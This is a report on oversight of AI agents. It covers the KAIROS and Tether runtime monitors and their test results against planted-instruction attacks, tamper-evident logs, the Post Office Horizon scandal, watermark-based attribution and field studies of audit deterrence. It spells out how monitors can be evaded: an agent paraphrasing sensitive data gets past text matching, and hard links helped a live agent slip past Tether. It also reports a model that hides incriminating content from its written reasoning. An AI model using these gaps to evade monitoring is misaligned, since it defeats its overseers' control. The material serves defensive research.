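The agent runs inside a small virtual machine and connects to the outside only through the files of its working directory, the network, and the terminal where the user gives the task and reads the answer. The monitor runs outside the machine. Tool calls, typed commands and scripts the agent wrote all reach it as the same file and network operations, so the agent cannot avoid the monitor by writing code. The monitor also requires no changes to the agent, so it can be used with a closed commercial product.

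Hempel and colleagues claim to guarantee that every effect passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that an effect the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile, provided that effects have no other way out, the monitor and its host machine are sound, and the company providing the AI model doesn't work with the attacker.

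For each effect e, the monitor applies a policy written by the operator:

- Refuse, if a rule forbids e.
- Release, if every value that steers e matches a value from a trusted source, and the data in e is cleared for its destination.
- Defer, in all other cases.

The steering values, such as a recipient, a web address or a command, determine what the action does. The rest of the content may be untrusted, since a summary of a stranger's email has to contain some of the stranger's words. The monitor keeps one list of values that the agent has received from trusted sources and another of values from sensitive sources. Both lists grow only through what the agent reads, so the agent cannot add a value to the trusted list by writing it.

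What happens to a deferred effect depends on where it would take place.

| Effect | What the monitor does | What the agent experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | Makes the change on a copy and leaves the original alone | It sees the changed file and carries on |
| A request that needs only a confirmation, such as sending a message | Holds the request at the network boundary | It receives a stand-in confirmation and carries on |
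| A request for content, such as loading a web page | Gets a decision before sending anything | It waits |

The monitor passes deferred effects to what Hempel and colleagues call a decision oracle. In their tests this was a second language model without tools, but it could be a person. The oracle receives the user's task, the history of the run and notes on where each doubtful value came from. The notes state the source plainly, for example that a value came from a particular file and not from the user's message. They avoid the word "untrusted" because a language model tends to treat it as a verdict. The oracle can release only what the policy has deferred, and it cannot overturn a refusal. If it fails or returns nonsense, the monitor refuses the effect.

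Waiting can produce better evidence. In one example, an agent follows an online guide to set up a software project, and the guide includes a step that installs a small script, as many legitimate guides do. If the monitor had to decide at that point, it would have to either break every legitimate setup of this kind or let the script in. Instead, it puts the script on the copy and lets the agent continue. Later the script runs and tries to send a private key to an outside address. The policy blocks this, and the oracle, which now has evidence of what the script does, discards it.

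The gates in the previous section have to decide quickly, before an action becomes irreversible, while KAIROS postpones that point. In the customer email case, it could have held the message at 09:00:16, given the agent a stand-in confirmation and released or discarded the message later. If the company had declared customer files sensitive, the monitor would have detected B's address, deferred the email and noted that the address came from B's file. It would also have deferred correct replies containing A's own details, so the outcome would have depended on the oracle's judgement.

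The prototype can keep only one such group of held effects open at a time. If another effect needs holding, the oracle has to decide on the open group first, so it cannot always wait until the end of the task.

### What the tests of KAIROS measured

AgentDojo, the test set that Ray also used, has 97 user tasks and 629 cases with an instruction planted in the material the agent reads. Hempel and colleagues tested several defences on it, each with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

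| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent (a model derives tool permissions from the task) | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

CaMeL was the safest but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. KAIROS let a few more attacks through but did not measurably reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed. It completed 85.1 per cent of them against the undefended agent's 82.7, but that is a difference of two or three tasks with only one run per defence, so it is probably due to chance. Under attack, KAIROS had a larger lead in completing users' tasks, plausibly because an agent that follows a planted instruction often abandons the user's task, whereas KAIROS returns a message that the action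 did not go through and that the agent should continue with the rest.

Hempel and colleagues then removed deferral and the oracle, so that the monitor refused everything the policy could not approve. Attack success changed by no more than the variation between runs, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of ordinary tasks. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the provenance check. Deferral and the oracle kept the check from making the agent far less useful, and they were seldom needed. In ordinary runs the policy released 83 per cent of effects without using the oracle, and the oracle wrongly refused only one effect.

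The defence's advantage was smaller on harder tests. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, it cut attack success from 37.8 to 1.7 per cent, but it also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 55.5 to 37.1 per cent. The harm from stand-in results seems to accumulate, since tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90 per cent of their success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62 per cent. On AutoDojo, where an attacking program rewrites its texts over six rounds to get past the defence, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4 per cent without a defence. Most of the successful attacks were in tasks where the user had told the agent to do what a document says, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. Hempel and colleagues regard the 8.8 per cent as a lower bound, because a person who knew how the oracle worked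 could succeed more often.

The speed and security figures come from different set-ups. At the real boundary, KAIROS added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request. For the attack tests, Hempel and colleagues replaced that boundary with an adapter that converted each simulated tool call into an event, because AgentDojo's tools run only in memory. The policy could then refer to named tools and their arguments, while the deployed monitor sees only files, addresses and content, and would probably have to defer more. No published test has yet shown the fall from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent at the real boundary.

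### When the agent disguises the data

The monitor in KAIROS compares text because it has no access to the agent's internals and so can't follow a value from the file where the agent read it to the email where it appears. It converts the values in the file and the email to lower case, removes the spaces and looks for a match.

If the agent rewrites a trusted value, the match fails and the monitor defers an effect it could have released, which only causes a delay. If the agent rewrites sensitive data, the match also fails, but the data then looks harmless, and the monitor releases it if the destination is trusted. The monitor can also miss sensitive data that hasn't been reworded, if the operator has declared a particular file sensitive and the agent moves the data to another file before reading it.

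Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that an agent may follow planted instructions completely but does not deliberately disguise data. If an agent does disguise data, only the three guarantees about the boundary remain. Every effect still passes the monitor, but the monitor may release data without identifying it correctly. This is the design's most important limit for anyone worried about an agent that conceals its aims. Attaching the labels of everything the agent has read to everything it does afterwards would close the gap, but by their account the monitor would then defer nearly every effect after the first untrusted text.

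An effect on an outside party is also generally final once the monitor releases it. A wrongly released file change may still be repairable, but a wrongly released message usually isn't. The monitor doesn't hold back the agent's answer to its own user, because Hempel and colleagues exclude harm caused by the answer's text from their study.

### Tether: labels on files

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to track data. The system, developed mostly at Google DeepMind and Google, is for agents that type commands into a terminal. Because a short command can start a script that does almost anything, Tether runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system instead of trying to predict its effects from the text. It holds the command's network requests and records the calls that the program makes to the operating system. From these calls, it works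 out which of 11 basic actions, such as read, copy and upload, the command performed. If the policy permits each of these actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files; otherwise, it discards the copy.

Each file carries labels, and each action updates them. Suppose a company marks its server inventory as sensitive and allows the agent to upload status reports to an outside site.

| Command | What Tether works out | Label of the report afterwards | Decision |
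|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | A public file goes to an outside site | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive content moves into the report | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report | A sensitive file goes to an outside site | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and last commands are identical, and only the history recorded in the label distinguishes them. The label would also persist through any number of temporary files.

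Instead of comparing text as KAIROS does, Tether treats any file a script writes as containing data from the files the script has already read, even if the script copied nothing. Encoding or paraphrasing the data inside a script therefore doesn't remove the label. The agent's working memory also has a label. It becomes more restrictive when the agent reads sensitive text, and the files the agent then writes inherit it. This approach protects better against disguised data, but it wrongly blocks some work.

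Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two collections of recorded agent runs, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. It blocked all 344 harmful runs and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7 per cent. Seventeen of these false alarms came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opens secret files incidentally. Another 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, which an operator might want to know about.

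For comparison, they ran the same cases through Auto Mode, a monitor in the coding agent Claude Code that uses a language model to judge commands. It caught 91.6 per cent of the harmful runs and wrongly blocked 9.7 per cent of the harmless ones. When they gave it Tether's rules in writing, it wrongly blocked only 3.5 per cent of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether did, but it caught only 89.2 per cent of the harmful ones. It also missed attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line does not show what a script does.

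The score of 344 out of 344 covers only runs in which every action took place in the foreground and fell within what Tether can model. Among the remaining runs that they could replay, Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2 per cent in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 per cent in LinuxArena required someone to understand the content, for example because the agent put harmful code into a file that it was supposed to edit, which no label can reveal. Many others used databases or background processes, which Tether can currently block outright but not follow in detail.

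Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by running it on traces from the benchmarks and correcting the rules, so the results partly reflect how well the policy fits those benchmarks. Because the runs were recordings, no agent could respond to a block by trying something else, a response that Ray found to matter. A smaller experiment used a live agent that tried to get around the monitor in ten tasks. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at first and in none after they repaired the gaps it exposed, one of which involved hard links (second names for the same file).

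Sistla and colleagues also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish seven properties of the policy for runs of any length. One is that data marked secret never enters the agent's working memory. The proofs cover the 11 basic actions. Tether's translation of real system calls into those actions has to be checked by testing, and the hard links show why.

### Does the record grant the permission?

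In these systems the gate stops the action, and the record improves the gate's decisions. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example that separates the two roles. Two agents share a budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each sees only its own accounts, and both write to a shared log. If both spend their full amounts at the same moment, the log correctly shows a total of $105,000, which is $5,000 over the budget.

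In Sterling's design, agents can only submit proposed changes to a central program that has access to the whole state. The program checks each proposal against fixed rules, accepts or rejects it, and adds exactly one entry to a log that nobody can delete from. A rejection includes the rule that the proposal would have broken. Sterling proves that the rules always hold and that the log is complete. But the program will also enforce a badly written rule, and a human supervisor can approve changes that break a rule.

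Past entries can also be direct inputs to a rule. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, describe an agent that tests a client's websites for weaknesses under a contract that allows 10,000 web requests. A monitor compares each request with the history so far and blocks any beyond the limit. It also blocks redirects to sites that the client does not own. David and colleagues prove that the agent cannot break the contract even if an attacker controls the model, but the proof covers only actions that pass through the monitor and that the monitor describes correctly.

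Some designers keep evidence separate from permission. *Agent libOS* (2026) presents a system that links every action to the model call, tool and human decision behind it, but never treats this record as permission to act. The separation makes sense where an agent could influence the record. KAIROS addresses the same danger by keeping the agent's own output off the trusted list. Both approaches prevent an agent from authorizing its own actions.

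### Undoing what the agent did

When a gate lets something harmful through, the record may still help to reverse it. Databases have done this for decades with a write-ahead log. Before changing any data, the database writes the old and new values to a log in permanent storage.

Suppose a bank moves 100 from account X, which holds 500, to account Y, which holds 200. The database logs X's change from 500 to 400, Y's change from 200 to 300, and then a final entry that commits the transfer. If the power fails, the database uses this log when it restarts to make sure the two balances still total 700. If the failure came before the final entry was written, the database restores any old balances it had overwritten. If it came after the final entry but before Y's new balance reached the disk, the database takes the 300 from the log and completes the transfer.

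Here a record does restore control, because the database controls every value it changed and can prevent anyone from acting on a half-finished transfer. KAIROS uses the same technique for files. It logs each file's earlier version before changing the copy, and discards the changes if the oracle rejects them.

Systems for undoing an agent's work extend this to tools. Hempel and colleagues describe Cordon, which groups a task's tool calls, makes reversible changes on a shadow copy and delays outside effects until it has checked the whole group. Atomix sorts effects by whether it can delay them, compensate for them or do neither. Other systems take a snapshot before any command whose effect is uncertain, or pair each tool with an action that counteracts it.

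Such systems are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run for long periods, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. The 27 include works that only correct the agent's memory or repair an interrupted task. Reversing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion, was rarer still. According to the survey, an agent must record how to reverse an action when it performs it, because nobody can later reconstruct an old value that wasn't recorded.

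*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's memory from the world. Anyone who controls the memory can always cut it back to an earlier point, because it is only data. A change in the world can be reversed only if another action cancels it. For actions with outside effects, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* borrows the saga, a method from database research that divides a long transaction into steps and gives each one a compensating step. If several agents have worked on the same data in turn, compensating for one agent's work may require changes to the work of the others.

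*Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that restoring a saved copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work. It proposes five classes of reversibility, R0 to R4, which a gate can check before a tool call. By default, the gate requests approval for actions in R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the existing rules. An action's class also depends on the deployment, because deleting a file is serious unless there is a tested backup.

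*Task-State Governance* (2026) applies a similar classification to agents that operate ordinary programs through the screen. Clearing an unsent draft is reversible. A mistaken notification is compensatable, because a second message can cancel it. A completed financial settlement is irreversible. The undo window shows which steps it can and cannot restore, so the user does not expect a complete return to the earlier state.

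Once an agent has sent an email, the most anyone can do is apologize or ask the recipient to delete it, because the recipient may already have read it. The damage from a disclosed secret depends on what the secret was. If an agent leaks a password, the company can change it and make the leaked copy useless, but that doesn't undo anything a stranger did with the password before then. There is no such remedy for leaking B's home address, because B cannot reasonably change it.

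Some mail programs offer an "undo send" button, which works because the program waits several seconds before sending the message. During those seconds the message is still on the sender's side, where a person or a gate can discard it. The button disappears afterwards.

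## Whether the record can be trusted: court findings and tests of logs

The gates and rollbacks described so far depend on records that match what happened. Engineers can largely ensure that nobody has changed a record since a program wrote it, but they have no comparable way to ensure that the record was true when it was written. The British accounting system Horizon shows what can happen when an institution assumes that its records are true.

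### How a log exposes later changes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can find two texts with the same hash in practice. To build a tamper-evident log, the logging program computes each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

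h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Here are three entries from the customer email, with invented, shortened hashes. The last column shows the hashes that would result if someone rewrote entry 1 so that the search returned only A's file.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change to entry 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search by surname returns the files of A and B | 7c1 | 2bd |
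| 2. Agent drafts an email to A | e40 | 0f8 |
| 3. Mail server accepts the email | 95a | c63 |

If an employee makes this change to hide the faulty search, anyone who recomputes the first hash gets 2bd, while the log still holds 7c1. If the employee also replaces 7c1, the second hash no longer matches, and replacing that hash causes a mismatch in the third.

An employee who can rewrite the whole file can replace all three hashes and make the chain consistent again. A digital signature prevents this if the employee doesn't have the secret key that the logging program uses to sign each hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But the company usually holds the secret key, so it could rewrite its own log and sign the result.

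If the company has already sent the latest hash, 95a, to an auditor or a customer, they can detect the rewrite because the new log ends in c63. That one hash is enough because it depends on every earlier entry. They can also use it to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end, which would leave a shorter but still valid chain. A company that sends out a hash once an hour can still rewrite up to an hour of entries undetected.

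*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) ranks log protection in four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveys had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. The paper also notes that signing an old log protects it only from then on, since someone may already have altered it. The scale has no separate level for copies held outside the company, so a company that signs with its own key could reach the top level and still be able to rewrite its logs.

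*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* traces such logs to compromise recording, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's classic security principles. Under this principle, a system that can't prevent a break-in should at least record it reliably.

### What a valid chain leaves open

A valid chain proves that the entries are the ones the program originally hashed. If the program had wrongly recorded at 09:00:03 that the search returned only A's file, the chain would contain that error and still be valid.

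It also doesn't prove that the log is complete. If the agent sends a second email through a web form that the logging program doesn't monitor, the log will have no entry for that email, and the chain will still be unbroken. Numbering the entries would reveal deleted entries, but not actions that were never logged.

A hash chain also does not establish why the agent acted. Suppose the log contains the agent's explanation that it opened B's file "to confirm the delivery address". The hash shows that the agent produced this sentence, but the explanation may be false. A model's written reasoning is an uncertain record of what caused its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control that reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

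### Horizon

The Post Office introduced Horizon across its branches in 2000. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches under contract, used it to sell stamps, pay out benefits and take bank deposits. The computer company ICL, later absorbed into Fujitsu, designed and operated Horizon. Mr Justice Fraser's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) explains how a branch balanced its accounts. At the start of each trading period of four or five weeks, the branch's cash and stock were supposed to match Horizon's figures. Horizon then recorded every change and computed how much of each the branch should have at the end.

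Suppose a branch starts with £10,000 in cash, takes in £30,000 and pays out £25,000. It should have £15,000 left. If a software error records a £2,000 deposit twice, Horizon shows £17,000, and the subpostmaster appears to be £2,000 short. A theft of £2,000 would leave the same shortfall, so comparing Horizon with the till can't distinguish the error from the theft. Someone would have to check the deposit against a source outside Horizon, such as the bank that received it. One question for the trial was whether and how Horizon made such comparisons.

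The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to cause shortfalls. It blamed the shortfalls on carelessness, fault or crime by the subpostmasters, and it prosecuted many of them itself. In the first section's email example, a company might have blamed the human operator because it had no log, but the Post Office blamed subpostmasters mainly because of the log it had.

A group of 555 subpostmasters sued. After the trial on Horizon, the court found that the system had contained bugs, errors and defects. It ruled in the subpostmasters' favour, as their barristers Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) report in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*.

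Another issue was remote access. The Post Office had long denied that anyone outside a branch could alter its accounts, but Fujitsu staff could do so without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Fraser also had to decide whether Horizon restricted who could make such changes and whether it logged them. A hash chain with outside copies would have exposed an edit to an old transaction, but not a new transaction that Fujitsu staff inserted under a subpostmaster's name, because that would have been a valid new entry. Detecting such an insertion would have required a reliable record of who made each entry.

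Fujitsu held fuller audit data, which the Post Office had to obtain through "ARQ requests". The parties disputed whether Fujitsu's charges had discouraged the Post Office from making them. In many of the criminal cases, nobody had obtained this data and examined it for signs of a fault in Horizon. According to the Court of Appeal's *Richard Hawkes & Ors. v Post Office Limited*, Fraser's findings showed that concerns about Horizon were not adequately investigated, or were not fully and accurately disclosed to the people being prosecuted, or both.

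### The convictions and the inquiry

The leading criminal appeal is *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), which concerned 42 former subpostmasters whom the Post Office had prosecuted for crimes of dishonesty between 2003 and 2013. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had referred their cases to the Court of Appeal because the convictions appeared to depend on Horizon being reliable. The court quashed 39 convictions and dismissed the other three appeals. According to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024), it held that a fair trial had been impossible in the 39 cases and that bringing those prosecutions at all had been an affront to the public conscience. The court quashed more convictions later in 2021.

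The total number of people affected is less certain. Guildhall Chambers estimates that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014. Lloyd's October 2026 Press Association report, *Post Office scandal*, puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Both figures count prosecutions rather than convictions.

The public inquiry shows how much work it can take to reconstruct events afterwards. By its own count, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) held 226 days of hearings, heard 298 witnesses in person and disclosed 274,604 documents to the main participants. It published Volume 1 of its final report, on the human impact and compensation, on 8 July 2025. In its *End of year newsletter* (2025), the inquiry said that its chair was still writing the rest, which will cover who knew what about Horizon and when. Volume 1 was still the latest volume on the inquiry's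 website in July 2026. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, the rest was very unlikely to appear by September 2026.

More than twenty-five years after Horizon was introduced, the official account of who knew what is probably still unfinished. Accounting entries are only a small part of the evidence the inquiry needs. It also needs emails, minutes and testimony to establish who received warnings about Horizon and what they did about them.

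### Five conditions for an auditable agent

Nian and colleagues set out what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict about an AI agent.

| Condition | What the auditor has to establish | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Entries name the tools but omit what went into them and what came out |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context it acted | Retries, approvals and handovers are missing |
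| Policy checkability | Whether it complied with a rule | The log lacks a field that the rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | The log names the agent that called a tool, but not the agent that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record can be trusted | A database administrator can edit entries unnoticed |

They argue that each condition can fail while the other four hold, and they define measures that distinguish different failures. For example, a log may have an entry for every action but too little detail to reconstruct any of them. A log that covers 90 per cent of a run's phases may be missing a single step or a thousand. They don't say what scores are good enough, because that depends on the rules and risks of each deployment.

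The five conditions don't rule out entries that were false when written, which was the failure that mattered most in Horizon. The formal model treats each entry as a partial observation of something that happened, so entries can be incomplete but not false. The integrity condition concerns changes made after an entry is written. A signed, detailed log that recorded a single £2,000 deposit twice could therefore meet all five conditions.

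Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six well-known open-source projects as evidence that agent software falls short in practice. Their scanning tool reported 617 security problems, 64 per cent of which were tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan is weak evidence about logs because it looked for security flaws rather than missing entries, and only 134 of the findings were in the tool's highest confidence class. A later version of the tool reported 680 problems in the agent OpenClaw, but an automatic review classed 615 of them as probable false alarms.

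### One missing field

Their mathematical result concerns rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". When an auditor applies such a rule to a log, the outcome is "comply", "violate" or "undecidable", written ⊥. Let Fπ be the set of fields that rule π requires, and let F̂(s) be the fields the log preserves about step s. The rule is decidable only if the relevant steps together supply every required field:

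Fπ ⊆ F̂(s₁) ∪ F̂(s₂) ∪ … ∪ F̂(sₙ)

If a required field is missing from every one of these steps, it is also missing from their union, so the condition fails and the outcome is ⊥. Adding steps or entries helps only if one of them contains the missing field.

Suppose a company requires a named employee to approve every email before the agent sends it. The agent sends 10,000 emails, and the log records the time, recipient, full text, tool, agent version and source files for each one, but not whether anyone approved it. The auditor can't tell from these 60,000 values whether the agent followed the rule for any of the emails. If the company adds an approval field, and it contains an entry such as "approved by Jones at 08:59" for 9,990 emails and "no approval" for the other ten, the auditor can immediately identify ten violations.

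The software has to write "no approval" explicitly. If it creates an approval entry only when someone approves, a missing entry could mean the agent skipped approval or the logging program failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that the log could mark the start and end of each phase, but they regard this as an open measurement problem. The approval field also needs a link to the exact text the employee saw. Otherwise, a reader couldn't tell whether Jones had approved an earlier draft without B's address.

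The result is stricter than ordinary reasoning requires. Suppose a manager must approve an email before it is sent, and the log records that an intern approved it but not when. The email clearly broke the rule, but the case is undecidable under the formal definition because the time is missing. An auditor may also find the approval elsewhere, such as in the company's chat messages. The proof covers one log and one list of required fields, so it is best read as a design principle that designers should decide which rules an auditor will have to check, then make sure the software records every field needed to check them.

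It also does not cover rules that take judgement to interpret. One of the paper's examples is a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer, which is close to the rule broken in the customer email. The five conditions are not yet enough to check whether an agent has followed such a rule.

### Rebuilding who wrote what without a log

Sometimes the log is gone and only the agents' text remains, for example when someone has copied it into a report. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could still identify which agent wrote each passage.

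The method has to be in place before the agents write anything. Each agent gets its own key, which slightly shifts its choice among possible next tokens. On two sets of mathematics problems, this had no significant effect on accuracy. An auditor who holds all the keys can later give each token j a score xⱼ(a) for each agent a. The score tends to be higher for the agent that wrote the token, but one token shows very little, so the auditor averages over a window of w tokens starting at position t:

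f(t, a) = (xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)) / w

The auditor tracks how far the leading agent is ahead of the runner-up. It places a boundary wherever this lead changes markedly and assigns each resulting segment to the agent that dominates it.

The method attributed tokens with an accuracy of 0.818 to 0.867 in tests with four to six agents in three arrangements. Two language models that divided up the text without the keys scored below 0.33. In each setting, the better of two older ways of embedding a signal was 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points less accurate than the new method.

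Nian, Cao and colleagues ran a separate test on another collection of transcripts, in which several agents had failed at a task and human annotators had marked the agent at fault. They damaged the transcripts, repaired them as far as the embedded signals allowed, and then used three procedures to identify that agent. The table gives the range of results across the three procedures.

| Transcript | Agent at fault correctly named, no signals | Agent at fault correctly named, with signals |
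|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35.20–54.33% | 33.13–54.16% |
| Boundaries between speakers corrupted | 24.54–33.54% | 35.28–37.00% |
| All agent identifiers removed | 0–4.17% | 21.51–24.45% |

The signals helped greatly once the identifiers were gone, but more than three in four verdicts were still wrong. No company should discipline anyone or disable an agent on that basis alone. Even with complete transcripts, the best procedure named the right agent only slightly more than half the time, because knowing who wrote a sentence doesn't show whose mistake caused the failure. Differences of a few percentage points probably mean little, since one procedure with signals scored higher on the corrupted transcripts (37.00 per cent) than on the complete ones (33.13 per cent).

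The tests assumed honest agents that all embed their signals. Heavy rewriting erodes the signals, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test attempts to remove or forge them. The method also works only on text, so it has nothing to score if an agent deletes a database without writing anything. Nian and colleagues accept that this kind of recovery can't check rules or repair a tampered log. They also note that the scanning tool and the recovery method, like the Aegis gate, come from their own group, so independent replication would strengthen the case.

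### Evidence from courts and laboratories

The Horizon judgments concern a record that an institution relied on for years, with people's liberty at stake. A court can compel the record's owner to produce documents and answer questions, which no laboratory test does. But courts hear only the cases that people manage to bring, so they can't establish how often such records are wrong. *Abuse at the Post Office*, published by Middle Temple, one of the English barristers' associations, maintains that the evidence is entirely accurate in the vast majority of cases. It recommends that investigators consider whether the data is reliable whenever a defendant disputes it, or can't explain it but denies dishonesty.

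In a laboratory, researchers can measure an error rate because they keep the undamaged transcript to check against. They also choose what damage to introduce. Nobody in the recovery tests had a reason to hide anything, whereas the Post Office was prosecuting people using a record whose weaknesses it failed to disclose.

Measuring how often the logs of deployed agents are wrong would require comparing a random sample of entries with independent evidence of the same actions, such as bank statements or recipients' copies of emails. Neither the Horizon cases nor the laboratory tests provide such a sample.

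## Field studies: whether records are read and whether audits deter

The Post Office relied on a record that was sometimes false. A true record can't block anything by itself either, but it can still influence what people do if they expect someone to read it and punish what it reveals. This effect is called deterrence, and economists describe it as a comparison. A person who is tempted to break a rule will hold back if

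p × q × L > G

Here p is the chance that someone checks, q is the chance that a check leads to a sanction, L is what the person loses if sanctioned, and G is the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose an official could steal $1,000 and would lose the equivalent of $4,000 if punished.

| Chance of an audit (p) | Chance that an audit leads to a sanction (q) | Expected loss | Does stealing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
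| 4% | 50% | $80 | Yes |
| 100% | 50% | $2,000 | No |
| 100% | 10% | $400 | Yes |

In the last row, auditors check every project and the official still steals, because the checks seldom have consequences. Few people calculate this exactly, and p must be the chance the person believes in, which may be far from the true chance.

### The threat of an audit

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) raised the probability of an audit, p, from about 4 to about 100 per cent in a randomized trial. The trial covered 608 villages in East and Central Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. Every village had to account for all the money it received, so the written record was equally complete everywhere. After the budgets were fixed and before building began, the study's staff told 283 villages that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their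 project.

To measure how much money went missing, Olken collected evidence from outside the villages' own accounts. Engineers dug ten small holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some material always gets lost during building, so the team also built four 60-metre test roads to measure the normal loss.

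In the villages without the announcement, about 28 per cent of the reported spending on the main road materials and labour was missing, compared with about 19 per cent in the villages that expected an audit. Olken estimated the effect in six ways, with and without smaller works such as culverts. Five of the estimates lie between 7.6 and 9.1 percentage points. The sixth is 4.8 points and could easily be due to chance. Olken settles on a reduction of about eight points.

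The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction. Olken found no significant difference between villages that auditors visited during construction and those they visited only after the engineers had measured the roads.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing in villages where an audit was certain. The auditors reported a problem in 90 per cent of these villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger, a missing receipt or a skipped step in tendering. These raise suspicion but do not prove theft, so q stayed low. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, and the more realistic penalties were embarrassment when the auditors read out their results at a public meeting and defeat at the next election. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6 per cent in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years.

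Officials also cheated where the record was hard to check. Even in villages without the announcement, the reported prices were close to the real ones, since anyone can find out what a load of sand costs. Officials overstated the quantities instead, which nobody could verify without digging up the road. In the audited villages, officials gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, and the auditors did not examine hiring. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that one kind of corruption replaced another, though relatives may also have been more reliable workers.

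Having more people look at the accounts reduced missing spending less than audits did. In a second experiment, Olken distributed hundreds of invitations in each village to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but total missing spending hardly changed. Missing wages did fall, probably because workers had a reason to watch their own pay, while no one in particular had a reason to check how much gravel was delivered.

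Unlike the Javanese officials, mayors in Brazil did not know whether an audit was coming. From 2003 the federal comptroller's office drew municipalities in a public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to check how it had used federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been through an earlier audit with others that the auditors were visiting for the first time. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made later legal action 20 per cent more likely. The comparison is fair because the lottery chose at random who had an earlier audit. The study counted the corrupt acts that auditors found, so the fall could also have come from mayors learning to hide their dealings. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no support for it.

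Mayors could not know how many lotteries the government would hold during their term, and they seem to have estimated their risk of being audited from audits nearby. Avis and colleagues found that each audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent in places with a local AM radio station, but they found no such effect in places without local media. They also fitted a model of mayors' decisions to the data, in which fear of legal consequences accounts for 72 per cent of the reduction. The exact share depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits their finding that legal action increased mainly in municipalities with a judicial district.

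The earlier audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as forms filled in wrongly or medical supplies stored badly. A likely reason is that a threat can only influence choices, and few people choose to fill in a form wrongly. Although Brazilian law allows severe sanctions against corrupt bureaucrats, Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that the same audits changed little among the bureaucrats working under the mayors. In the short run, only managerial practices improved, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. An audit that frightens the mayor may therefore have little effect on the people who handle the contracts.

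### Telling people that someone has looked

A hospital trial comes closer to the logs in this report, because the record was a computer log of who had opened which patient's file. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) describes the trial, which took place at a large academic medical centre in the United States. Over seven months in 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the file of a patient they weren't treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night to say that the system had identified them as having opened a record without a known work-related purpose, and that this was a privacy violation. It did not contact the other 225.

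| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations in total | 4 | 326 |

The system logged both groups the same way, and the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over. Only the warned employees learned that a person or program had read the log and found their names in it. The email also reminded them of the rule, which may have caused part of the effect.

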